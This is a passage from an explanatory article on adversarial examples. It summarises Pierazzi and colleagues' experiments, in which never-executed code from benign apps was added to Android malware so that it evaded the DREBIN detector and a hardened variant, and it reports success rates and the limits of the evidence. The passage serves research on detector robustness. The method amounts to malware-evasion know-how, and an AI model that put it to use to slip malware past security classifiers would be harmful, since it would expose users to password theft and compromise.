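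Pierazzi and colleagues also use their conditions to compare eleven attacks on images, sound, text and software. In the ordinary image attack, the limit on the norm both keeps the picture's meaning the same and makes the result look genuine. Software needs a separate test for each, because a modified app can keep its function but look obviously tampered with, or look normal but no longer work.

### Malware that still works

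To test the framework, Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. They attacked DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker knew everything about both detectors and added code from harmless apps to malicious ones. The added code never ran, so the malicious function stayed the same.

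They altered only malware that the detector had caught, and made one version that barely passed as harmless and another that passed by a wide margin. Their software sometimes failed to produce an altered app at all.

| Detector | Unaltered malware it caught | Attempts that produced an altered app | Altered apps it classified as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 5,330 of 5,952 | 85.0% to 89.5% | 100% |
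| Hardened version | 4,108 of 5,952 | 73.3% to 80.4% | 100% |

If the software failures are counted as failed attacks, the overall success rates are 73.3% to 89.5%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute these failures to bugs in a research tool and see no theoretical obstacle. Adding the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than 2,000.

The hardened detector forced the attacker to change more features, so it was more robust by the L0 norm. However, the altered apps differed little, in measures of the finished program, from those that fooled DREBIN, and most remained within the normal range for harmless apps. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates the protection. The hardened version may still have made the attack somewhat harder, since fewer attempts produced an altered app. But it missed 31% of the unaltered malware, while DREBIN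 missed about 10%.

The evidence for the four conditions is uneven. The researchers installed and started each altered app on a simulated phone, which shows that it opened but not that all its features worked. Their main evidence that the apps kept their original function was that the added code never runs. To support plausibility, they took the added code from real apps and compared the altered apps with harmless ones, which is weaker evidence than asking analysts to inspect the results.

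Both detectors examine an app's code without running it. A detector that records only what an app does while running would receive the same input before and after the change, because the added code does nothing. The altered app is therefore adversarial for DREBIN but cannot change the run-time detector's answer.

### What replaces the norm

For look-alike characters, a norm can still be useful if it measures the displayed text. Boucher and colleagues suggest limiting the largest pixel difference between images of the two strings. This limit would allow the Cyrillic letter but exclude the misspelling and every paraphrase. Whether paraphrases should be excluded depends on what the attacker needs to preserve. The spammers and malware writers that Gilmer and colleagues describe need to preserve only a message or a function.

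Requiring a change to preserve content or function is a better general condition because it keeps the reference label the same. If an altered app still steals passwords, it is malware no matter how much code the attacker has added, and a detector that labels it harmless is wrong. If changing a single byte stops the app from doing any harm, "harmless" is the correct label.
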